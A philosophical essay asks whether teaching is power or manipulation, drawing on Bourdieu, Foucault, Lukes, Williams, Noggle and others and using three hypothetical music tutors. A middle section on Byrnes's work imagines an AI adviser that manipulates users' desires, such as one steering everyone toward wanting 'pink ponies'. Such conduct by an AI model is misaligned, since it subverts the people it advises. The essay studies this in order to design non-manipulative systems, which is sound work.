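Bourdieu and Passeron made a more general claim in *Reproduction* (1970), which does not depend on anybody's cunning or resentment. They held that all teaching is symbolic violence because it is "the imposition of a cultural arbitrary by an arbitrary power". The culture taught is arbitrary in the sense that no universal principle, whether of physics, biology or the spirit, requires schools to choose it. A sociologist may still be able to explain exactly why French schools teach Racine's tragedies and not dockers' songs. The power is arbitrary too, because a teacher's authority depends on which social groups are dominant. The teaching is effective because pupils mistakenly take that authority to be legitimate.

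The claim covers parents as well as schools, and gentle teachers as well as harsh ones. Bourdieu and Passeron remarked that a teacher who showers pupils with affection gains a subtle means of repression, since she can always withdraw the affection. They would have recognised this in the affection tutor, and would have said that the listening tutor also imposes something, because the pupil did not choose Bach and the tutor's reasons for choosing Bach come from her own schooling.

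This claim is about which subjects schools select, so it proves less than it may seem to. As with calculus, a school's reasons for choosing a subject do not make what it teaches false. Bourdieu and Passeron could answer that nobody disputes the notes of a fugue, and that the school imposes the belief that fugues are worth hearing. But they present their theory as numbered propositions, and the proposition that no universal principle favours any culture's choices is closer to a premise than a finding. Bourdieu's survey of taste could not establish it, and Aquinas or Lewis would deny it.

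In his later work Bourdieu explained why people who see through such an imposition often go on obeying it. According to Lukes (2005) in *Power*, a study of how the powerful secure compliance, Bourdieu thought that society trains the body, through ways of standing, walking and speaking, at a level that conscious criticism hardly reaches. This is plausible, since many working-class adults who think opera snobbery absurd still feel out of place in an opera house. But Lukes doubts that talk of "inscribing" society in bodies explains how the training works or how long it lasts. He suggests that decades of feminism have probably changed how young women hold and use their bodies.

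### Power that makes people want things

Michel Foucault argued that power gives people wants, as well as stopping them from doing what they already want. His most famous example, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), is the Panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard could see every inmate without their knowing whether he was looking. The inmates would have to behave as if he were always watching, and in time they would supervise their own behavior.

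Foucault thought that modern societies often govern people's pleasures in a similar way. Lukes explains that Foucault doubted people became free when they threw off sexual prohibitions, because advertisers and experts soon told them what a healthy and fulfilled body should look like. Foucault summed up the message as "Get undressed – but be slim, be good-looking, tanned!" The philosopher Sandra Bartky applied the idea to a woman who checks her make-up half a dozen times a day. Nobody orders her to, and she would probably say she likes to look nice.

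Lukes discusses the political scientist Clarissa Hayward's study of two Connecticut schools. At North End, in a poor and largely black city neighbourhood, teachers insisted on obedience, partly to protect children from the dangers of the street. At Fair View, in a rich white suburb, pupils argued with their teachers, helped to make the rules and learned to direct their own conduct. Hayward argued that Fair View's standards of character and learning, which nobody there thought to question, limited pupils as firmly as North End's rules did, and that pupils who broke them suffered at least as much.

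Teachers can also shape what pupils want through ordinary work such as grading, which is Tanabe's (1998) example in *Social Power and Education*. A teacher doesn't need to threaten a class that knows she will grade it, and her grades matter because university admissions officers rely on them. A boy who has learned to think of himself as "only a 'C' student" may never consider applying to a prestigious college, even though no one has refused him anything, and he may feel no disappointment.

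The power view is most persuasive here. The affection tutor's pupil might notice that he is trying to please her. The listening tutor's pupil believes he is trusting his own ear, but she trained it, and he has no other to check it against. If power can produce the wants and judgments people use to assess power, then a pupil's sincere delight in Bach does not show that he escaped his tutor's power.

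### What Foucault did not claim

The presence of power in every lesson doesn't show that teaching is nothing but an exercise of power. Every lesson also takes time, but that doesn't make teaching merely a way of using up time. A defender of the power view has to show that nothing else explains or justifies what the pupil comes to love. Foucault, whom many people regard as the source of this view, refused to conclude that there is nothing but power.

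Foucault (1983), in *The Subject and Power*, defined the exercise of power as acting on other people's actions. Someone who exercises power may tempt or persuade, or make one course easier and another harder, but the other person must still be able to respond in more than one way. "Power is exercised only over free subjects," he wrote, and he denied that a master has a power relationship with a slave in chains, because the slave has no choices left to influence. By this definition, a teacher who gets a pupil to do anything has exercised power. All teaching is therefore almost certainly an exercise of power, but that claim is much less alarming when power includes persuasion.

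Foucault also distinguished power from communication and from the ability to do things, although he thought the three nearly always came together. A school combines them, since pupils acquire skills there, exchange questions and answers with teachers, and live under surveillance, rewards and punishments. When the listening tutor says that the theme has returned, she communicates something about the music, and she may also be steering the pupil. We cannot tell whether her remark is true by describing how it steers him.

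Foucault was more explicit in a 1984 interview, *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*. He distinguished power relations, which people can change or reverse, from domination, in which the relations have become fixed and one side has little freedom to act. His example of a reversible relation was the interview, in which a younger questioner might start out intimidated by him and end up intimidating him. His example of domination was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, steal his money or refuse to sleep with him, but none of this reversed their positions.

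Foucault then applied the distinction to teaching. He saw nothing wrong with someone who knows more telling others what to do and passing on knowledge and techniques. The problem was how to avoid subjecting a child to a teacher's "arbitrary and unnecessary authority", or a student to a professor who abuses his position. He called it "a horrible exaggeration" to say that the search for truth is only concealed power. Mathematicians' institutions and ways of reaching consensus involve power, but he thought this did not invalidate mathematics. He disagreed with the people who tended to exclaim "So it isn't truth after all!" when they heard him connect truth with power.

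Lukes regards these late statements as a retreat. Foucault's earlier rhetoric suggested that power makes people what they are and leaves no space free of it. Lukes argues that once Foucault granted that people interpret and sometimes reject what society asks of them, he was restating the sociological commonplace that upbringing forms individuals. Lukes adds that Foucault described how prisons and similar institutions were designed to work but did not investigate how far they succeeded. He makes a related criticism of Hayward, that she says little about the freedoms that came with the norms at Fair View. Those norms did constrain pupils, but they also encouraged them to criticise rules and challenge authority.

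These criticisms seem right, but the commonplace is still worth remembering, because a teacher who never raises her voice can easily suppose that she has no power over her pupils. Foucault's distinction also separates the tutors. The listening tutor's pupil can correct the tutor by pointing to the score, while the affection tutor's pupil can only sulk back or leave. The paid tutor's pupil can challenge anything she tells him about a fugue, but not her arrangement with a record label, because he does not know about it.

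### Is it good to call kind teaching "power"?

Some philosophers of education have thought that exercising power is always objectionable, a view Tanabe quotes from Patricia White. He replies with the case of a mother who makes her sick child take medicine, plainly using her power over the child for the child's benefit. He adds that parents and teachers may use power to bring people to the point where they no longer need anyone's guidance. The listening tutor presumably wants her pupil to be able to manage without her.

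Bingham (1998), in *Power Transformers*, a reply to Tanabe, asks why anyone would want to call such kindness "power". He rejects one possible reason, that it lets teachers keep their power without feeling guilty, and prefers another, that whatever we call power remains open to challenge. In June 1976, twenty thousand schoolchildren in Soweto marched against a decree that made Afrikaans a language of instruction in South African secondary schools. Someone could have defended the policy as good for them, since many of their future employers would speak Afrikaans. The children saw it as part of apartheid and refused.

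Bingham treats the language lessons as benevolent in themselves, which is generous to the government that ordered them, but his point doesn't depend on whether they were. If the children had been allowed to object only to teaching that failed to benefit them, officials would have gone on explaining the benefits. Even when something is good for a pupil, it is useful to be able to ask who decided that it was. Asking this does not imply that nothing is good for pupils.

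### Does the critic need a standard too?

Nancy Fraser, in *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981), and Charles Taylor, in *Foucault on Freedom and Truth* (1984), both argued that Foucault relied on norms he would not acknowledge. He described schools and clinics in terms that make readers want to resist them. Fraser asked why, on his account, anyone ought to resist domination instead of submitting to it. Taylor argued that something can be imposed on people only if it frustrates purposes they have, and disguised only if there is a truth behind the disguise. Neither would be possible if power produced all our purposes and all our truths.

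This is a serious problem for anyone who says that there is nothing but power and then complains about it. A defender of the power view can respond consistently in two ways. He can stop complaining and merely describe who shapes whom, though few people who write about schools could do this for long, especially while using words like "violence". Or he can admit that he has norms, as Foucault in effect did when he recommended as little domination as possible. He need not say that these norms would hold whatever anyone felt, and might instead hold them as Carlsmith does, as things he cares about and can give reasons for. The criticism therefore does not prove that Lewis's Tao exists. But once the defender admits that he has norms, he can tell better teaching from worse, so he has given up the claim that formation and manipulation are indistinguishable.

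A second reply is that the power view undermines itself. Its defenders teach it in lectures and books, so by their own account they are exercising power over students. Bourdieu and Passeron noticed this and compared it to the liar paradox. If a teacher tells you that all teaching is illegitimate violence and you believe him, you have no reason to accept anything he teaches, including that claim, while if you think his teaching is legitimate, you must think the claim is false.

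The paradox is less damaging than it looks, because a belief can be imposed and still be true. Suppose French sociologists in the 1970s were promoted for saying that all teaching involves power, and their students agreed in order to pass their exams. The claim might still be true. So it isn't undermined when applied to itself, but the claim that truth is only what the powerful get others to accept is. That second claim would be true in departments where its supporters made the appointments and false in a college run by admirers of C. S. Lewis, and its supporters could not say that the college was mistaken.

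A more careful defender can limit the power view to preferences, arguing that there are facts about history, mathematics and schools but none about what deserves to be liked, so teachers who change what pupils like are only exercising power. This is consistent, because the power view is itself a claim about facts. But it now rests on the sceptic's old claim that no preference can be mistaken, rather than on a discovery about power, and a history of prisons can't establish that claim.

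The third reply is that if the affection tutor, the listening tutor and a friend who lends you a record all manipulate you, then "manipulate" means only "influence". We would then need a new word for what the affection tutor does and the friend doesn't.

A defender of the claim that all teaching is manipulation could answer that a word can be useful even if it applies to everything of a certain kind. All human beings are mortal, and "mortal" still means something. This is fair, but we understand "mortal" because we can say what it would be like not to die. So the defender needs to describe influence that would not be manipulation, even if he thinks it never occurs. Perhaps it would leave the pupil able to notice, question and reject it. We could then compare actual lessons with this description, and some would come closer to it than others. If he says that no description is possible, he should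 stop using the word "manipulation". He could still say that teachers change pupils and that he sees no important difference between one way and another, but he would no longer be accusing them of anything.

### Who decides what people really want?

Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, wanted to keep the accusation and explain when it is justified. His 1974 essay, reprinted in his book, describes three dimensions of power. Imagine a town that might build a music school. The first dimension is the power to win when the council votes on the school. The second is the power to keep the question off the agenda, as a wealthy group might do. The third is the power to shape people's wants and beliefs so that the dispute never arises. If residents have grown up believing that music lessons are not for people like them, nobody will ask for a school, and an observer may report that everybody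 is content.

Lukes thinks getting others to want what you want them to want may be the supreme exercise of power. He doesn't conclude that all upbringing is domination, since much of what we take to be true and good comes from it. In the original essay he held that exercising power over someone means affecting them against their interests. As Tanabe noted of a theory based on this definition, the mother with the medicine is an awkward case, because she seems to exercise power in her child's interest. By 2005 Lukes treated domination as only one kind of power, and allowed that depending on another person can sometimes make someone freer.

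We still have to say what is in people's interests when they don't complain. They may be content because someone has misled them, or because they have what they want. Lukes suggested that we can discover people's "real interests" by finding out what they would choose if they were relatively free of the power in question. Ted Benton objected that an outside observer still has to decide which imaginary conditions count. We would need to know how much of the old influence to remove and whether some new influence had replaced it. If we imagined someone growing up under very different conditions, it might not make sense to speak of the same person's preferences. Another critic, Colin Hay, complained of academics in ivory towers who claim to see interests that ordinary people are too deluded to notice.

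If a theory counts both complaint and contentment as evidence that power is at work, we cannot use it to tell whether power is at work. A Marxist might say that Bach distracts a miner's son from his real interests, and an admirer of Bach might say that the boy's upbringing had hidden his real interests from him. Each could treat the boy's failure to agree as further evidence.

Lukes answers that the arrogance of some critics is no reason to deny that people can mislead others. He cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's report that members of women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh soon stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. A woman who has no property, no schooling and no right to divorce may say that she approves of modesty and self-denial, but it would be rash to take this as her settled view. Such evidence is convincing if the groups gave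 the women new options and did not simply put new pressure on them. Lukes also grants that what counts as a real interest depends partly on what a researcher is trying to explain, and that no single list of interests will settle every dispute.

That concession makes his theory more modest and more believable. It also shows that a critic who says a contented person has been wronged needs a standard external to that person's present preferences. Lewis and Lukes agree on this, but Lukes looks for the standard in what people choose when they have better options, while Lewis looks for it in the Tao.

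### Acceptance that power has produced

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) proposed a test for states that requires less knowledge of anyone's real interests. A state that coerces people and tells them that it would be wrong to resist owes them a justification, and its power can't be that justification, because might does not imply right. The Spartans did not need this kind of justification for holding the Helots in subjection, since they openly treated them as enemies. Thrasymachus's rulers do need one, because they want their subjects to think that obedience is just.

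Subjects may accept a justification, however, because their rulers have drilled them into accepting it. Williams therefore held that acceptance does not count if "the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that is supposed to be justified. He called this the critical theory principle. Suppose a government defends its rule by pointing out that everyone approves of it. If they approve only because government schools have taught nothing else, the defence is circular. Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power.

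Williams put the idea from the believer's side in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). If I learn that I accept a moral claim only because someone's power made me accept it, I have no reason to go on accepting it. The law may force a girl to attend geometry lessons, and without that force she might never have heard of Pythagoras. But she has followed the proof, so compulsion isn't her only reason for believing the theorem. A Roman boy who believes that it is sweet to die for Rome, and who can find no ground for this except that Rome brought him up to say so, has no reason to go on believing it. We can judge both cases without knowing whether goodness is independent of human attitudes.

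Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the test can discount people's acceptance of power even when nobody has dominated them. Imagine a citizen who approves of his government because its rule over a distant province makes him proud of his nation. The government's power has produced his approval, but it has coerced the people of the province, not him. Aytac concludes that the test detects bad reasons for accepting power rather than domination. So if a pupil's approval of a teacher fails the test, the approval can't vindicate her, but the failure doesn't show that she has wronged him.

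Calling a private tutor "coercive" stretches the word, since she is not a state. The tutor who teaches through warmth and coldness comes closest, because a teenager may find an adult's coldness a real punishment. Suppose she defends her methods by saying that her pupil now agrees that Bach was worth it. If he agrees only because two years of those methods taught him to, his agreement does not justify them. He may still love Bach after he realises this, since learning where a liking came from does not always end it. If he later studies the fugues and finds things in them that she never mentioned, he has a reason besides her approval to think they deserve attention. This would support her judgment of Bach, but it would not excuse her coldness.

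The listening tutor does better, though not as easily as the geometry teacher. Her pupil accepts that Bach rewards attention because he has paid attention and enjoyed the result. A defender of the power view will say that her teaching also produced the enjoyment. That is true, and it is the difficulty Williams admitted. But if the pupil can use what she taught him to disagree with her, for example by pointing to what makes a cantata she admires dull, he has a reason for his judgments besides her influence. He should be less confident that he can judge music for himself if he has never disagreed with her after two years.

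The paid tutor's pupil can disagree with her in the same way, so his belief that Bach is worth hearing also passes the test. The label's money influenced which composer he studied, but it did not force him to hear anything in the music. He probably also believes that his tutor chose Bach for his sake. No one coerced him into that belief, so Williams's test does not apply. The test concerns attempts to justify power, and the label never tried to justify its power to him, because he did not know it had any.

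## If every lesson causes a change of desire, what separates counsel from manipulation?

A successful lesson makes a pupil want something new, and so does a good advertisement. Someone could therefore suspect that teachers only manipulate without ever having heard of Bourdieu's theory of class or Foucault's theory of government. The suspicion requires only the ordinary thought that desires have causes and that a skilful person can supply those causes.

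### Whose will pressed the button?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, came to this suspicion while looking for a way to design AI systems that can advise people without manipulating them. He could not find a definition of the difference that would help.

Most of his argument also applies to human teachers. What people want in the long run is partly unsettled, and others can change it. Even an adviser who only gives us true information can change our goals. A girl whose biology teacher tells her how some farmers keep pigs may stop wanting bacon and start wanting to close the farms. If changing someone's goals were enough to count as manipulation, the teacher would have manipulated her.

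Byrnes thinks people usually distinguish counsel from manipulation by asking whose will an action came from. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the press seems to be Bob's doing. But this treats a person's will as uncaused, when everything we want, including our deepest wishes, has causes such as hunger, upbringing and circumstance. Byrnes argues that the better an observer can predict you, the less sense the observer can make of the idea that a choice began with you rather than with whatever influenced you.

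He adds that we choose between the words partly by whether we approve, calling an influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. This is why a bestseller can be called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a dispute that supports him. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called several sales practices manipulative, and Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. She suspected that they had inferred the manipulation from shoppers' choices that the two economists thought irrational.

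Approval affects whether we call something "counsel" or "manipulation", but the words may also describe other differences. People call a killing "murder" or "self-defence" partly according to their sympathies, but whether the dead man was armed is still a matter of fact.

### Explaining as a plan for someone's mind

Byrnes is attracted to the idea that a counsellor, unlike a manipulator, has no stake in what you end up wanting, but he rejects it because a good explainer cares a great deal about what happens in the listener's head. He wants an AI system to resemble "a disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and thinks up better ways to set them straight. Such a nerd plans to produce a particular state of mind, and since beliefs and desires affect each other, the plan will change what people want as well as what they think.

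A manipulator, like a teacher, chooses a state of mind and looks for ways to produce it. So if manipulation is deliberately producing a chosen state of mind, a geometry teacher manipulates her students when she draws a third diagram because they didn't understand the first two.

This shows that having such an aim can't be what makes influence manipulative. But understanding is an unusual aim, because few methods can produce it. A pupil who accepts Pythagoras's theorem because someone hypnotised her, or promised her chocolate, does not understand it. She has to see how each step follows. A teacher who wants her to understand therefore can't use most of the manipulator's methods, even those that would work if the teacher only wanted her to agree.

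A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that an AI system could try to make people fully understand the evidence without trying to affect their conclusion. The listening tutor could likewise make sure that her pupil hears the theme return upside down, then leave him to decide whether he likes it. She would probably still hope that he does, but she need not act on that hope.

Another commenter proposed a way to tell whether an adviser is steering the listener. An AI system whose goal is to make everyone want pink ponies would adapt its arguments to each listener, so we could predict where every conversation would end without knowing the listener. We would need to know what the listener is like to predict the outcome of honest advice.

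By this test, we should be a little suspicious that all three tutors' pupils love Bach. If the listening tutor taught thirty teenagers, we would expect several to prefer Schubert and a few to take up the drums. If all thirty came to love Bach best, she would probably be doing more than pointing things out. The paid tutor has a financial reason to keep working on those who prefer Schubert. However, a geometry teacher hopes that all thirty of her pupils will accept Pythagoras's theorem, and nobody would be suspicious if they did, because the proof explains why they agree. So the test works only if we already know how much disagreement the reasons allow.

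### Clear cases near a blurred line

Several of Byrnes's readers thought he had given up too easily. One said that there are clear cases of both guidance and manipulation, and that consenting to therapy or coaching turns what might have been manipulation into guidance. Another replied that plenty of people consent to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them. Consent is a prediction about what the therapist will do, and it may be wrong.

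That reply shows that consent cannot settle every case, but it doesn't affect the clear cases. Cohen's theory allows for both kinds of case. He argues that no set of conditions defines manipulation, and that we call an influence manipulative when it seems apt to compare it to operating a machine. The comparison is more apt if the influencer exploits a weakness, acts covertly, produces effects the person doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. These features come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary, but a forged letter from a dead grandfather is still far more manipulative than a geometry proof. Cohen also counts much tact as manipulation, such as soothing an insecure guest so that conversation goes more easily, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

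Another objection was that we can define deception without mentioning free will. Suppose Helen wants to cross a river cheaply, and Andrew, who owns a toll bridge, tells her falsely that the ford has flooded. He can predict that she will believe him and pay. She then acts on a false belief in a way that serves his aims at the expense of hers. This description doesn't assume that Helen's choice had no causes. Byrnes answered that he had discussed free will mainly to open readers to the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. That claim is much more modest than saying the distinction between counsel and manipulation is an illusion.

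Max Harms, whose work Byrnes had criticised, distinguished plans from values. If an AI system tells him that a shop is closed, it changes his plan to go there but not what he cares about. If it tells him intense stories about pigs suffering, it may change how much he cares about pigs, and he would rather it didn't. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated how much plain facts change what people want. Harms's distinction has some appeal as a precaution for a powerful machine, but it can't help a tutor, because educating a preference means changing what someone cares about. Harms had admitted that a rule against all such changes would discourage an AI system from talking about the history of philosophy.

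Pupils will pick up tastes from somebody, but that doesn't make every deliberate influence on them acceptable. The encyclopedia entry gives a good counterexample to a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle changes to how choices are presented. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The rival was bound to get some bumps, but that does not excuse this one. Likewise, to judge whether a tutor's influence is acceptable, we have to look at how it works.

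### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the ones relevant to what we are doing. Desires should match what we believe we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw our attention to things in proportion to their importance. Noggle holds that someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals.

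This covers methods that have little else in common. Iago gives Othello false beliefs about Desdemona and a rage that nothing she did justifies. Noggle also imagines a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He doesn't deceive her, since she knows what he wants, but he tries to make her give his wish more weight than she should. The affection tutor does much the same when she turns cold.

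The same methods can move people towards an ideal, and then Noggle calls them "non-rational counselling". Someone may describe starving children vividly so that you give their suffering the weight it deserves. A psychologist may condition a patient to want what the patient already believes he has reason to want. By this reasoning, the affection tutor's warmth might have been a kind of therapy if her pupil had been an adult who believed Bach was worth loving but could not enjoy him. Her actual pupil was fourteen and thought Bach was dull, so she was giving him a desire his own beliefs did not support.

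Noggle considers defining the ideal settings by objective ideals or by the ideals of the person being influenced, but chooses the influencer's ideals. He compares manipulation to lying, since someone who says what she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. His choice also means that people can always tell by examining their own intentions whether they are manipulating someone.

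It follows that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, since he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and says we should condemn the man for his racism. One of Byrnes's commenters raised the same difficulty about the disagreeable nerd, who may not be able to tell whether he is explaining an important truth or a conspiracy theory.

In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) objects that a theory like Noggle's must consider whether the influencer's ideal for the other person is valid. The example of the racist may not prove this by itself, because we can condemn him severely enough as a racist without also calling him a manipulator. The objection is more convincing in the case of a cult leader who keeps recruits awake for three days because he sincerely believes that exhaustion opens the mind to truth. He means to bring them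 closer to what he sees as the ideal, so Noggle would have to say that he isn't manipulating them. Most people would say that he was wrong about how exhaustion affects judgment, and that he manipulated his recruits despite his sincerity.

Noggle's more recent theory, defended in a 2025 book, is that manipulators work by inducing mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes tricking people into a faulty belief or feeling from pressuring them to act against their own better judgment. A parent gives in to pressure, for example, when her son nags her into buying a phone she still thinks he shouldn't have. This explains how lying and nagging can both be manipulation, though they seem different.

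The mistake account of manipulation may not explain enough about pressure. The affection tutor's pupil makes a mistake if he practises Bach to win back her smile while believing that he ought to be revising for an exam. But he could sensibly decide that a pleasant lesson is worth an hour of Bach. She would then have put pressure on him without causing him to make a mistake. Cohen worries instead that mistakes may not be bad in the right way to explain why manipulation is wrong. People often feel violated when they discover that a friend has manipulated them, but they seldom feel violated when they get something wrong. De Marco and Davies (2026) arranged for Noggle and Cohen to set out their theories in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* and respond to each other's.

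### Tracking reasons

Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if, without those reasons, it would stop working or the influencer would stop using it. The affection tutor's smiles would have worked just as well to make her pupil love a feeble composer, so they don't track any reason to love Bach. Massimo Renzo's similar theory fits her even better. He says a manipulator exploits people's efforts to respond to reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Her pupil may be right to love Bach but still love him for the wrong reason.

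Thomas Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, uses a related idea to argue that we have a moral right against interference with our minds, much like the right against interference with our bodies. It protects us from actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. This answers part of the causal argument. A proof and a hypnotist can both cause a pupil to believe a theorem, but if the proof convinced her, she would have stopped believing it on that basis had she found a gap in the proof.

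With tastes, it is harder to say which reasons count. When the lessons began, the pupil accepted no reason to love Bach. If only the reasons he already accepted count, neither the listening tutor's influence nor the affection tutor's tracked them. If the relevant reasons are whatever really makes Bach worth loving, the theory assumes that something does, which a sceptic would deny. A possible middle position counts a feature of the music as a reason if the pupil would respond to it once he could hear it, but this uses his trained responses to assess the training.

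### Hidden motives and identical lessons

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers subliminal advertising, if such advertising works, and Iago's planting of Desdemona's handkerchief. But it misses sulking, which can be manipulative even though everyone notices it. If we say instead that the manipulator hides an intention, the definition covers the paid tutor but still misses a teenager who nags his mother for a phone, since he hides nothing.

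Michael Klenk (2024) argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that manipulators choose whatever method will be effective and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He had already argued in *(Online) manipulation* that such influence can be quite open. In an example he takes from Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she calculates that they will win the election, and she would use slogans if those worked better. Klenk thinks she is manipulating her voters. He says the same of video recommendation systems that offer people whatever will keep them watching.

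The paid tutor could be just like this politician. Suppose she listens carefully only because doing so produces the most lasting customers, and would turn cold if that sold more records. Klenk's theory then explains how two tutors who give identical lessons can differ, which a theory concerned only with the lessons cannot do. However, Klenk also suggests detecting indifference by comparing the influencer's method with the one somebody would choose in order to reveal reasons. That comparison would not expose the paid tutor's indifference, because she uses the same method as the listening tutor. We would need to know what she would do if the incentives changed.

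She might also not be indifferent. Perhaps she loves Bach, teaches by listening because it lets pupils hear what she hears, and takes the label's money as a bonus. Klenk would then have no complaint about her lessons, but her pupil might still be upset to learn about the money.

Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. In a simple version, each tutor tells her pupil exactly what she is doing. The listening tutor could say that she was repeating a passage so that he would notice the left hand, and the lesson would go just as well. The paid tutor would probably lose some of her pupil's confidence. The affection tutor might say that she would be unfriendly until he practised, and he might still give in, so being open about her tactic would not reduce the pressure on him.

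### What may a teacher teach as justified?

Philosophers of education have disagreed about indoctrination in much the same way. Besides the three marks in Ranalli's division (content, method and outcome), they have proposed a fourth, the teacher's intention. Ivan Snook chose intention in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), where he held that a teacher indoctrinates if she intends her pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence.

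Snook's proposal has the same weakness as Noggle's first theory. A sincere zealot may intend his pupils to follow the evidence, which he thinks is overwhelmingly on his side, and still produce dogmatists. The other marks of indoctrination still need a standard. To identify it by content, we have to know which doctrines lack good support; by method, which methods are rational; and by outcome, when a person holds a belief more firmly than the evidence warrants.

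Michael Hand tried to supply such a standard for morality in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018). He held that a teacher may teach a moral standard as justified only if there is a robust justification for it. If its justifications fail, she should teach that it is unjustified, and if reasonable people still disagree, she should leave the question open. Hand thought a core of common morality meets this test and can be taught as justified, because people have limited sympathy for each other, are roughly equal in strength and compete for scarce goods. Under these conditions, cooperation would keep breaking down without rules against killing, stealing and lying, and duties to keep promises and help people in need. Nearly everyone therefore has a reason to keep these rules and to want others to keep them.

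A teacher can use this argument to tell Johnny why he mustn't hit Susie. The reason she gives is external to Johnny, to herself and to the customs of their town, since any group of human beings would face the same problem. It still depends on people wanting to avoid injury and get along, so it is not external to all human attitudes. Puolimatka overlooked this possibility when he treated appeals to what people want as merely imposing somebody's preferences.

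Hand also distinguished giving children moral beliefs from training their feelings and habits. He defined indoctrination in terms of beliefs, so on his account parents can teach a three-year-old to feel bad about hitting without indoctrinating her. This may be too permissive. As Peters worried about early training, a child could later reach a belief through reasoning that her training had already biased. Hand can reply that the argument for the rule against hitting is sound whether or not she was trained to like the rule, which the bandits could not say about humiliating strangers.

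His argument doesn't support teaching a taste for Bach, because a society doesn't collapse into violence when its members find fugues dull. If we extended his test to taste, the listening tutor could teach as fact that the theme returns upside down, but she would have to leave open whether the music is worth two years of a teenager's attention.

### Lies for the pupil's good

Teachers also often mislead pupils about small things. In *Benign Manipulation in Education*, Inon (2022) remembers thinking after one of his first days as a teacher that he had never lied so much in a day. He had told students he was sure they could do things when he wasn't sure, made exams sound more important than he thought they were, and taught that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, which is false on a curved surface.

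Inon counts any influence as manipulation if it involves deception, trickery, pressure, the subversion of reason or a failure to track reasons. He calls it benign if the influencer is trying to advance the other person's interests. He doesn't think benign manipulation is always right, and proposes judging it by its consequences, its effect on how both parties understand the situation, and whether it breaches the trust between them.

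One of his examples comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile*. When Emile asks what use astronomy is, his tutor takes him for a walk before lunch and pretends to be lost with him in the forest. Emile is soon hot, hungry and in tears, though they are only a few bushes away from the town of Montmorency. Knowing how to find north would be useful to anyone lost in a forest, so the tutor's pretence gives Emile a real reason to learn astronomy. The consequences seem good, and Emile understands astronomy better than he would have from a lecture. But he misunderstands what his tutor is doing, and if he ever finds out, he may wonder which other emergencies were fake.

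Children do find out. Inon quotes parents who used to drive the long way home from the grandparents' house so their baby would fall asleep. At two and a half, the boy asked why getting to his grandparents' house was so quick and getting home took so long.

The affection tutor might qualify as a benign manipulator, since she may sincerely want Bach to enrich her pupil's life. She does less well by the criterion of understanding, because her pupil learns about her moods from her coldness but nothing about counterpoint. The criterion of trust is most useful for judging the paid tutor. Her pupil relied on her to choose music for his sake, and she let a record label influence the choice without telling him. This is probably why she troubles people, and it would trouble them even if she had taught him nothing false about Bach. They need not believe that Bach is better or worse than anyone else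 to object.

Whether we should call her offence manipulation is less clear. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. A pupil and his parents plausibly have a right to know who else is paying his teacher. Infringing that right would explain why the teacher acted wrongly, even if nothing is wrong with the pupil's love of Bach.

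| Where the theory locates manipulation | Listening tutor | Affection tutor | Paid tutor | Standard the theory relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading someone away from an ideal | No, if she believes what she teaches | Yes, if she makes her moods count for more than she thinks they should | Not about Bach, but perhaps about her motives | The tutor's own view of how the pupil should think and feel |
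| Inducing a mistake | No, unless she misleads him about the music | Yes, when he gives in against his better judgment | Perhaps, if he wrongly believes she has no stake in Bach | What counts as a mistake in belief, feeling or choice |
| Failing to track reasons | No, if her pointing depends on what is in the music | Yes | Yes, if she would have taught any composer on the label | The reasons there are to love one piece more than another |
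| Hidden influence | No | No, when the coldness is obvious | Her lessons are open, but her motive is hidden | What the pupil could easily notice |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | No | Yes | Yes, if she chose her method only because it sells | An ideal of persuading people by showing them reasons |
| Deception, pressure or failure to track reasons, benign or not | No, apart from the odd white lie | Yes, but benign if she acts for his sake | Yes, if her silence deceives him, and not benign if she acts for money | The pupil's interests, understanding and trust |

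### Are standards of reasoning enough?

Most of the standards in the last column concern how people should think or treat one another, not which things they should love. A sceptic about beauty can accept that beliefs should be true, that evidence should be relevant and that tutors shouldn't conceal who pays them. None of these standards depends on the tutor's will. We can use them to conclude that Iago, Andrew at the toll bridge and the headmaster who forged a letter were manipulators, without any theory of the good.

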